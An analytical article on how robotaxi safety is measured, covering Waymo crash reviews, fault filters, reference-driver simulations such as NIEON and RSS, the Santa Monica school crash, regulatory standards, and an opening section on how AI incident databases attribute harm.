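The newsletter Understanding AI has repeatedly reviewed the reports of every driverless Waymo crash that injured someone or set off an airbag. It published the first review, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, in September 2024, and followed it with *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* and *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

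| Crashes up to | Number reviewed | Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | Waymo possibly or partly at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| Mid-February 2025 | 38 | Not given here | 3 at most |
| Mid-August 2025 | 45 | 26 | 4, plus a wheel that fell off |
| Mid-March 2026 | 78 | 48 | 4, plus a freeway stop |

In the third review, four of the 45 crashes involved no driving mistake. One was the lost wheel, and in the other three a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Understanding AI reasonably did not blame the driving software for these. But the door crashes accounted for two of the seven most significant injuries in that period, so counting only crashes caused by driving errors would leave out a source of harm from the service.

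The freeway stop in the latest review shows the opposite problem, that Waymo's comparison "regardless of fault" can exclude a crash that a fault filter could include. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI treats the stop as one of Waymo's biggest mistakes, but the company's comparison excludes the crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

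These reviews have no benchmark. In ordinary traffic, roughly half of the drivers in two-vehicle crashes are not mainly to blame, so a low share of crashes blamed on robotaxis is informative only if it is well below half. In the latest review, the share was about 5% or 6%.

### What a fault filter changes

A San Francisco crash from January 2025 illustrates the case for filtering crashes by fault. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), an empty Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a red light when a Tesla drove into the line at 98 mph. The impact killed someone in another car, which bumped the Waymo. Counting this death against the robotaxi would not help measure how well it drives.

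Koopman opposes fault filters as the main measure but lists supporters' other arguments. They say that the cars' sensors record enough detail to establish blame and that insurers already assign it. They also argue that if robotaxis that are never at fault eventually replaced human drivers, far fewer crashes might happen, even if today's robotaxis are often in crashes that people cause.

The IIHS data allow an estimate of how counting only at-fault crashes would change the rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the primary contributor in five of its 64 crashes and may have been in five more, which gives a rate of 0.10 to 0.20 per million miles. They did not make the same judgement for human drivers, but a rough substitute is to assume that one vehicle was mainly responsible for each human crash. This counts every vehicle in one-vehicle crashes, half of those in two-vehicle crashes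 and about a third of those in larger ones. Using the study's counts, that is 54% of the vehicles involved, or 2.2 per million miles.

| Comparison | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Filter on both | 0.10 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 91% to 95% |
| Filter on Waymo only | 0.10 to 0.20 | 4.06 | 95% to 98% |

Mistakes in judging fault would not change the estimate much. If Waymo had been the main contributor in 20 of the 64 crashes, twice the upper figure, the reduction with fault filtered on both sides would still be 82%.

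Subtracting the at-fault rates from the totals shows that Waymo also had about 40% fewer crashes that others mainly caused. Some of that difference may reflect good defensive driving. Some may come from the roads, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. Testing these explanations requires data on the crashes that others mainly caused, which the fault filter removes.

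Koopman's main objection concerns incentives. A company that reports only at-fault crashes gains nothing on its own scorecard by avoiding other people's mistakes. Suppose human drivers have two at-fault crashes and two other crashes per million miles, and three robotaxi fleets never make an error that a court would blame:

| Fleet | At-fault crashes | Other crashes | Change in all crashes | Change in at-fault crashes |
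|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids half of other people's errors | 0 | 1 | −75% | −100% |
| Gets hit as often as human drivers | 0 | 2 | −50% | −100% |
| Brakes abruptly and gets hit twice as often | 0 | 4 | 0% | −100% |

If we count only at-fault crashes, the three fleets look equally good, even though passengers in the last one would be four times as likely to be in a crash as passengers in the first.

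Blame can also be shared. Koopman describes a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding car, which hit it, injuring one person in each vehicle. The operator said the other driver was "at most fault". If the filter counts only the party with the larger share of the blame, the robotaxi's bad turn is not recorded.

Koopman proposes deaths per mile, regardless of fault, as the main metric, with an at-fault rate beside it so that readers could see whether robotaxis reduce harm or merely shift the blame to people. But he first wants an independent body to assign fault by a published method, with rules for pending lawsuits and for settlements that don't establish who was to blame. No such system exists for routine robotaxi crashes.

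### Crashes from behind

Hard braking is the most plausible way for a robotaxi to raise other drivers' crash rates without being found at fault. In Jang's data from all US operators, driverless vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, counting only crashes above a minimum severity (ratio 0.121, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio is 1, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Without Waymo, the robotaxi ratio is 0.143, but the interval is wider, from 0 to 0.45.

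This method, called quasi-induced exposure, doesn't require mileage data. It uses the number of times others hit a vehicle as a measure of how much that vehicle is on the road. The assumption fails if the vehicle's own driving attracts crashes. If the robotaxi caused half of the 100 crashes from behind by braking too sharply, the right comparison would be 12 to 50, and the ratio would double to 0.24. The ratio would reach the human level only if the robotaxi's own driving caused about 88 of the 100.

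Jang looked for such a bias by checking how often the automated vehicle was stationary at impact. In side-on and intersection crashes, it was stationary far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. In same-direction sideswipes, for example, 65% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. Jang found no sign of the bias in rear-end crashes, where 52% of automated vehicles and 65% of human-driven cars were stationary. But this check would miss a car that was braking sharply but still moving when it was hit.

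Crash rates per mile give a better check, at least for Waymo. If Waymo's braking caused many extra crashes, other drivers should rear-end its cars more often per mile than they rear-end human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a lower rate, and Waymo's longer record shows 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries and 41% fewer with airbag deployments. Koopman's example of a fleet that gets hit twice as often is therefore a fair warning about the metric, though it doesn't describe Waymo well.

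In May 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a cat, and several cars ran into it and each other. In a later crash, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed, and another car hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues judged that an automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor in seven of 53 front-to-rear crashes, but it was the rear vehicle in only three of those seven. Always assigning fault to the rear vehicle would have missed at least four of them.

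### Relying on the operators' accounts

Nearly every judgement about who caused a robotaxi crash depends on the operator's own narrative. In one case Koopman describes, two robotaxis from the same company hit the same vehicle during a single tow. The company blamed the tow truck for positioning the vehicle "improperly", but later issued a recall to fix its own software.

Jang's study includes an accidental test of how much these narratives influence a reader. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify from each narrative whether the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle or was struck by it. Jang instructed it to go by which parts of the vehicles touched, never by fault, then compared its answers with a separate field in the federal reports that records the area of contact. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck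 the other. Automated vehicles appeared to do the striking in 4.1% of crashes by the model's answers, compared with 10.7% by the contact field.

Jang concludes that the model followed the operators' framing, and therefore used the contact field to calculate the 0.121 ratio. The instructions may have contributed to the error by defining a vehicle as "struck" if it was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding" when the other vehicle made contact, which adds a legal judgement to a question about geometry.

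People reading the same kind of narrative may do better. Teoh and colleagues required at least two of three researchers to agree on how to code a crash, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They coded the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in 14% of police-reportable crashes, close to the 10.7% in Jang's contact data, though the samples differ. But even careful readers can't recover what an operator leaves out. In Jang's data, at least 18% of the narratives for airbag crashes never mentioned the airbag.

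Even a simple count depends on accurate reporting. When Understanding AI checked Waymo's figures in 2024, it found that a programming error had left out two crashes with moderate injuries. Waymo corrected the error before publication. Four more injury crashes were missing because Waymo had recorded the severity as unknown or had first reported no injury. Including them reduced the improvement over human drivers from 73% to 67%. Waymo's definition of an injury crash now covers injuries of unknown severity. Outsiders could find the mistakes only because Waymo had released enough data to repeat the calculation.

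Waymo leaves fault to the courts and publishes no figures on it, so it avoids judging itself. But the data page that explains this also refers readers to the Swiss Re claims studies, so the company does use a substitute for fault when it wants to discuss responsibility.

### Empty cars

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, regardless of who is at fault. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Of those 31, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had occupants.

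Empty trips moderately lower Waymo's injury rate. If the empty cars had carried people and had led to injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have been about 74% instead of 81%. This calculation treats crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes and assumes that empty and occupied trips are otherwise alike.

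Whether to make the correction depends on the question. Someone comparing driving ability should make it, because empty seats reduce injuries without any improvement in driving. For someone measuring total harm, having fewer people exposed to injury may count as a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, though extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

### Crashes, vehicles and shares of a death

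A fault filter changes the unit of measurement as well as the number of crashes. US police records give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the right benchmark depends on how the fleet counts its own crashes:

| What the fleet counts | A three-vehicle crash adds, across all vehicles | US benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every crash involving its vehicle | 3 | 3.3 |
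| Only crashes in which its vehicle was mainly at fault | 1 | 1.9 |
| Every crash, divided by the number of vehicles | 1 | 1.9 |

The second row assumes that one vehicle is mainly at fault in every crash. A fleet that drove exactly like the average person but reported only its at-fault crashes would have a rate of 1.9, so it would look 44% safer than human drivers when compared with the human rate of 3.3.

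In an undated post, apparently from late 2025, Koopman applied the third method to deaths and calculated that Waymo had accrued 0.47 deaths from two crashes. One involved three vehicles, including a motorcycle, and appears to be a September 2025 crash in Tempe, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. The other involved seven vehicles and appears to be the crash at the red light in San Francisco.

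| Rule | San Francisco | Tempe | Total deaths charged to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every involvement | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal split among vehicles | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Fault filter, if Waymo was not at fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Koopman used the wrong benchmark when he judged 0.47 roughly comparable to a human driver's record. He compared it with 0.63, the probability that an average human driver would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles, but 0.47 is a number of deaths and should be compared with an expected number of deaths. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles by September 2025, and the 2024 US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would give 1.5 deaths over that distance. Waymo's share was therefore about a third of the average. Two crashes are still far too few to establish a death rate, as Koopman says, and the US average includes freeways and rural roads that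 Waymo rarely used.

Waymo also drove more than half of its miles to June 2026 after his count. Understanding AI's review of crashes up to mid-March 2026 mentions only the motorcyclist's death, so the total may not have changed by then.

Waymo's objection that fractional counts favour crashes with more vehicles applies here too. If each crash killed one person, a fleet with two fatal one-vehicle crashes would score 2 deaths, and a fleet with two fatal four-vehicle crashes would score 0.5. Koopman's split does add up to the correct total, the same one used in the usual national rate of deaths per mile. But it describes driving poorly because it ignores fault. It assigns a seventh of a death to the Waymo waiting at the red light, and would assign the same share to a robotaxi that had caused the whole pile-up.

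### A rate based on about three crashes

These choices became the subject of a public dispute in July 2026, when a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, these drivers are the better benchmark because robotaxis would replace them, and they are 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire drivers, but its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times theirs.

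Gothamist reported that Waymo's cars "cause" such crashes at the higher rate, although the study counted crashes the cars were involved in, regardless of fault. Miller points out that the San Francisco crash makes up a third of the case against Waymo, which implies about three crashes in total. With so few crashes, chance alone makes the 95% interval for Waymo's rate run from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate, even if the New York rate is known exactly. The comparison also uses a New York benchmark for crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities, where the streets and speeds are different.

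Removing the San Francisco crash would lower the ratio from 1.5 to about 1. A fair comparison would also require removing every New York crash in which someone ran into a for-hire car waiting at a light.

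## Testing whether a crash could have been avoided

A count of all crashes includes some that no driver could have prevented, but counting only those where the robotaxi was at fault leaves out some that a good driver would have avoided. An analyst can address both problems by estimating, usually through simulation, what a specified reference driver would have done in the robotaxi's place. Waymo has published a detailed method that compares its software with a model of an attentive human. The method is good at comparing reactions, but it starts the modelled human at the robotaxi's speed.

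### From a crash record to a comparison

The test has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the conflict. Engineers use police reports, photographs, vehicle data and video to work out where everyone was, how fast they were moving and what blocked their view.
2. Replace one of the drivers with the system being tested, and then, in a separate run, with the reference driver. The other party normally repeats its original movements.
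3. Simulate both versions.
4. Compare the outcomes. If both versions end in a collision, use an injury risk function to compare the probability of a serious injury.

Suppose the system's collision carries a 20% risk of serious injury and the reference driver's would carry 5%. By that standard, three quarters of the expected harm was avoidable.

The test also depends on whether the system is the initiator, the party whose surprising action starts the conflict, or the responder, which has to react to it. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, treats these roles as separate from fault and right of way. It also distinguishes conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance means not getting into a conflict, for example by keeping a safe distance or slowing down where the view is blocked. Collision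 avoidance means braking or swerving hard once a crash is imminent.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, alert and already looking toward the danger when it appears. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives like this all the time.

People respond faster when a danger develops faster. In four driving-simulator experiments, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds and were shortest in the experiment where the car ahead was closest and braked hardest. Older models often used a fixed reaction time for drivers instead, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected brake light.

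Waymo's researchers therefore made the response time depend on how quickly the danger becomes clear. Reviewers watch a video of a real conflict and mark the first surprising sign of danger, then the moment when the evidence is unmistakable. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. For 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the line that best fitted the drivers' responses was

$$\text{response time}=0.63+0.47\times\text{ramp-up time}$$

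with both times in seconds. If the danger becomes clear in half a second, the model predicts a response after 0.87 seconds. If it takes three seconds, the prediction is 2.04 seconds.

The 36 events came from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people. The researchers excluded drivers who were drowsy or looking away because the model is meant to represent an attentive driver. They also excluded five events in which the driver never responded, and at most three of the remaining events were crashes. Excluding those five events and including so few crashes could both make the modelled driver respond faster than a typical attentive driver, and so harder for a robotaxi to beat.

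Ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response times, but NIEON uses a single predicted value for each conflict. The result also depends on the reviewers' judgement of when a danger began. If two reviewers disagreed by less than 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13 feet, one of them chose the final value.

Waymo has since fitted similar models to other kinds of conflict. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers who face an oncoming car wait before responding because they are uncertain how the situation will develop. A reaction time taken from rear-end conflicts could therefore be wrong for head-on ones.

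Once NIEON responds, it brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in just under 0.3 seconds. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses the best valid result. A real driver must choose without knowing how each option will turn out, so this also favours NIEON.

### Making the test stricter

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON to help decide whether software is ready for driverless operation. Waymo puts the software in the responder's role in a library of simulated conflicts, many built from sensor data that the company recorded on a test track. It groups the conflicts by type, such as a vehicle cutting across the robotaxi's path. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than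 NIEON. The software must also do at least as well as NIEON across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

The software can do worse than NIEON in a single conflict and still pass. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with pedestrians, but good results within a group can still hide a weakness in one unusual situation.

Waymo adjusts the difficulty of the test by changing the first number in the response-time formula. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 mph, and the danger is clear at once. NIEON hits the pedestrian at about 10 mph if its response time is 0.63 seconds, but stops in time if it is 0.43 seconds. Software that hit the pedestrian at 8 mph would do better than the slower NIEON and worse than the quicker one. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo uses a quicker NIEON for conflicts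 with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because the potential injuries are worse.

The test also contains severity weights. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a MAIS 3 or worse injury reaches a threshold:

| Collision with | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 5% |
| A child on foot | 1.5% |
| An adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist | 10% |

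The low threshold for children compensates for an injury model that ignores age. But a collision that gives a vehicle occupant a 5% chance of serious injury counts as a serious-injury event, while one that gives an adult pedestrian a 9% chance counts only as a collision. The same thresholds apply to NIEON, so they do not directly favour the software, but they affect which improvements show up in the result.

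Passing the test is weak evidence of how often the software will crash on the road, because Waymo doesn't weight the conflicts by how common they are and deliberately chooses ones that are neither trivial nor impossible for NIEON. The test also leaves out what happens after the first conflict, such as another car hitting the robotaxi from behind when it brakes.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

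Scanlon and colleagues applied NIEON to fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo was running a driverless service. The city had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of those without knowing who would use the results or how.

Those reconstructions contained 166 road users whom the software might replace. The study excluded 56 of them because they were not in cars or other light vehicles, or were towing something. It excluded another 19 because the road no longer matched Waymo's map, lay outside its service area or had a speed limit above 45 mph. That left 91 road users in 72 crashes, and the software took the place of each in turn:

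| Role | Cases | Avoided without emergency action | Avoided by emergency action | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

The software avoided 100% of the crashes in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's role. In three of its seven collisions, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the researchers judged that it could not have prevented the crash. The other four happened at intersections.

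The 100% result is less impressive than it looks because many of the original drivers were impaired, and the simulated software did not repeat the initiators' mistakes. Researchers can use human crashes to test whether software makes the same errors as people, but those crashes don't include errors that only software would make, such as stopping on a freeway after a routing fault.

NIEON had no initiator results, because the software never created a conflict for it to respond to. The researchers ran it in the 16 responder cases that required emergency action:

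| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The software and NIEON differed by only two collisions, too few to show a general advantage in avoiding crashes. The evidence on severity is somewhat stronger, since the software left less injury risk in all six conflicts where NIEON crashed. Its main advantage was responding earlier. In three of those six conflicts, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve by the time of the collision.

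Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator, using some cautious assumptions, such as slower processing than normal. The results are for software from about 2021 or 2022 in a Chrysler minivan. Waymo has since replaced that system, so the company's later record on real roads is better evidence about the current one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to write down rules for careful driving and check whether the car followed them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes automated-driving technology, proposed one such set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a crash if they broke rules about safe distances or failed to respond properly when a distance became unsafe.

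For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front car brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>. There is a similar formula for sideways distance. When both distances become too short, the rear car must respond within *ρ* and brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder.

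Suppose an AI-driven car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). In the next lane, a car doing 10 m/s is indicating as it approaches a parked van. It pulls out 14 metres ahead of the AI-driven car, which has no room to swerve. If the AI-driven car has a response time of 1 second, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 75 metres, so the other driver has clearly broken the rules.

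| AI-driven car's action | Gap when the other car pulls out | Distance needed to avoid it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds after 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² | 14 m | 22.5 m | Crash |
| Responds after 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m | 16.3 m | Crash |
| Slows gently for 2 seconds beforehand, then does the same as in the first row | 18 m | 10.5 m | No crash |

Under RSS, the AI-driven car is not at fault in the first row. The cars were in separate lanes until the other one pulled out, so no following distance applied, and the AI-driven car then responded as required. But a careful driver would have seen the van and the indicator and eased off the accelerator.

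RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. This rule makes no difference here, because even hard braking comes too late once the other car has pulled out. It would matter with a gap of 20 metres, because the harder braking in the second row would prevent the crash. To apply the rule, the analyst would have to decide how much evasive effort to expect, which is again a choice of reference driver.

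The main advantage of RSS is that anyone with the speeds and distances can repeat the calculation. Unlike NIEON, it also covers how the car drove before the emergency, including whether it slowed where its view was blocked. But the result depends on the values the analyst chooses. For example, a car may pass parked vehicles faster if the analyst assumes that hidden pedestrians walk than if the analyst assumes that pedestrians might run.

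### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

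The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in less than two seconds.

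Waymo's comparison implies that the robotaxi started braking only about a quarter of a second sooner than the modelled human, if both braked as NIEON does. The 14 mph figure is sensitive to the modelled response time. A human who responded 0.1 seconds faster would have hit her at about 11 or 12 mph, and one who responded 0.3 seconds faster would have almost stopped. Waymo's claim that its car reacted faster than an attentive human is plausible, but the exact benefit is uncertain.

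Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that reaction speed is only part of avoiding a crash. A child appearing between cars during school drop-off is foreseeable, so a careful and competent driver would already be taking extra care.

A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed matters. It assumes that the modelled human responded after 0.63 seconds, the robotaxi responded a quarter of a second sooner, and both braked as NIEON does. It also assumes that the car was in the same place when the girl appeared, whatever its speed.

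| Speed when the girl appeared | Impact speed, modelled human | Impact speed, robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 23 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | No impact |
| 13 mph | No impact | No impact |

The 0.63-second response time comes from rear-end conflicts, but the pattern holds for any response time from 0.4 to 1 second. Even the slower human would have stopped in time from 13 mph. The robotaxi would probably have stopped just short of her from 15 mph, which had been the speed limit until 40 feet earlier.

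This supports Koopman's argument that the crash may have been avoidable, but it doesn't show how fast a careful driver would have driven. Many human drivers might have gone faster than the Waymo. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymos, unlike many people, obey the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. The Waymo could therefore have driven better than a typical human but worse than a careful one.

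NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, according to the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). This question is broader than the one Waymo used its model to answer. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published final findings. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause.

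### Speed before the conflict

The same limit applies to every test in which the reference driver starts the conflict at the system's speed and position. In the table above, a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph would have hit the girl at 23 mph and still done better than its reference driver. A metric that set the attribution factor to 0 whenever the system did at least as well as NIEON would attribute no harm to the robotaxi for that crash or for the real one at 6 mph.

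One of the Chandler crashes shows the effect in real data. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. Waymo's software approached at the limit, so NIEON, the supposedly ideal driver, did too. Because it started faster, NIEON could not slow to the original driver's impact speed in time, and its estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the actual crash.

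Giving the reference driver the system's speed can also make the driver's performance look better. In 20 of the Chandler responder cases, Waymo's software avoided the crash without emergency action, for example by slowing early, and NIEON was not tested in those situations. The comparison therefore leaves out the conflicts that a cautious system prevents, and in the remaining cases it measures the system against a reference driver that benefits from the same caution.

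Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the NIEON comparison tests only collision avoidance, and suggest that a second reference model could cover conflict avoidance. The result is misused when someone cites it to argue that a crash as a whole was unavoidable. Koopman gives another example from January 2026, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it. Zoox called contact unavoidable, but if the driver had only just parked, a careful person might have expected the door to open and moved over or slowed down.

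A fuller test would start the comparison with the reference driver earlier. In Santa Monica, it could begin when the robotaxi turned into the side street, and assume the reference driver went at the speed of attentive drivers passing the same queue at drop-off time. Those speeds would be fairly easy to measure, but it would be harder to decide which ones count as careful, because almost any crash with a pedestrian is avoidable at walking pace. An analyst would also have to judge the right speed using only what a driver could have known before the child appeared, since it seems obvious afterwards.

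Better models of human behaviour may help. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built a simulated driver that repeatedly predicts what other vehicles might do and chooses actions expected to avoid unwelcome surprises. They adjusted it by hand to match human data from two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without changing the settings. It reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvres they chose. An earlier version of the model also handled blocked views with the kind of caution that NIEON lacks. But all three conflicts in the 2025 study were between vehicles, so the study is not yet evidence about how drivers behave near schoolchildren.

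### Reference drivers in regulation

Regulators have described the reference driver with very different levels of precision. The UN's regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which took effect in 2021, includes guidance with a numerical model of a "competent and careful" human driver. When another vehicle starts to cut in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

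That is a fixed response time of 1.15 seconds. On Waymo's formula for rear-end conflicts, NIEON would respond faster if the danger became clear in less than about 1.1 seconds and slower if it took longer. The comparison is approximate because the two models measure response time from different moments. Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed response times because a single value is too lenient in sudden conflicts and too strict in gradual ones. But a regulator can apply a fixed value without asking reviewers to decide when a danger became clear.

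The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words for a much broader standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already defines careless driving by comparison with such a driver, and the comparison covers all of a person's driving, including their speed when approaching a hazard. The Act does not define the standard in terms of response times or braking rates.

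*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares the UN, EU, German and UK rules for approving automated vehicles. It finds that the UN and EU rules rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk", mainly to life and limb. Germany's regulation is less consistent because parts of it seem to require no risk at all, while others require only no unreasonable risk. German courts use a separate standard, the ideal driver, to divide losses after a crash. The review describes the UK Act as the most consistent of the four, but also as generic.

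International standards allow either approach. Kusano and colleagues quote an example from ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving in simulated scenarios, in which a system should prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. A developer could use NIEON as that driver and compare only reactions in an emergency, or use a driver who slows down near schools and also test the decisions that led to the emergency.

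Under the UK wording, experts assessing the Santa Monica crash would consider whether the robotaxi should have been going 17 mph, but they could disagree about whether a careful driver would have chosen 17 or 13. A numerical model like the UN's would produce the same result every time, but it would cover only what the driver should have done after the girl appeared.

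## Harms that pass through a person's own choice

Harm from chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems often depends on what a person does in response to the output. The person might use an answer to defraud a stranger, stop taking a medicine on bad advice, or harm themselves after a long conversation. Engineers can test whether a robotaxi could have avoided a crash because they can predict how a car moves if it brakes earlier, but nobody has a comparable model of what a person would have done if a chatbot had answered differently. Incident databases, courts and legislators treat the person's choice in different ways, so the same harm can count fully against the system or not at all.

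### How incident records code the person in between

Databases usually set a low bar for including an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents from public collections, counts an event if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Its screening rule requires the system's development, use or malfunction to have contributed to the harm. A voice-cloning scam therefore counts, even though a person chose to commit it. The rule determines whether the system was involved, but not how much of the harm to attribute to it. The analysis also counts one continuous episode as one incident, so months of conversation with a chatbot count once, however many harmful replies they contain.

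The MIT tracker grades each kind of harm in an incident by three routes. As Giudici and colleagues describe them, direct harm is directly associated with the incident, indirect harm is secondary or mediated, and inferred harm is what the grader concludes from the other information about the incident. Their scores for 1,498 incidents imply these average grades, on a scale from 0 to 5 where 1 is negligible:

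| Kind of harm | Direct | Indirect | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

Of the ten kinds of harm, malicious content has the highest average under the direct grades, and financial loss has the highest under the inferred ones. The choice between direct and inferred grades can therefore change which harm looks worst, although the averages treat the grades as evenly spaced, which the scale does not justify.

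A harm graded "indirect" may not have passed through a person's choice, because harm can also spread through a market or another machine. According to Mylius, the tracker has separate codes for whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, 567 incidents (38%) fell under malicious actors, 314 (21%) under failures and limitations of AI systems, and only 42 (3%) under human-computer interaction, the category that includes delusions linked to chatbots. MIT reports that the proportion of intentionally caused incidents has risen each year, so a fault filter that excluded every intentional act as the user's fault would remove a growing share of the record.

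CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has a more detailed scheme. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 incidents and identified six ways in which AI use leads to harm:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system, against the developer's intentions | Criminals using ChatGPT to write malware |
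| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | An algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's care hours |
| Failure of human oversight | A supervisor fails to notice or overrule an error | Reviewers who accepted software's accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in its setting | Scheduling software that made workers' hours unpredictable |

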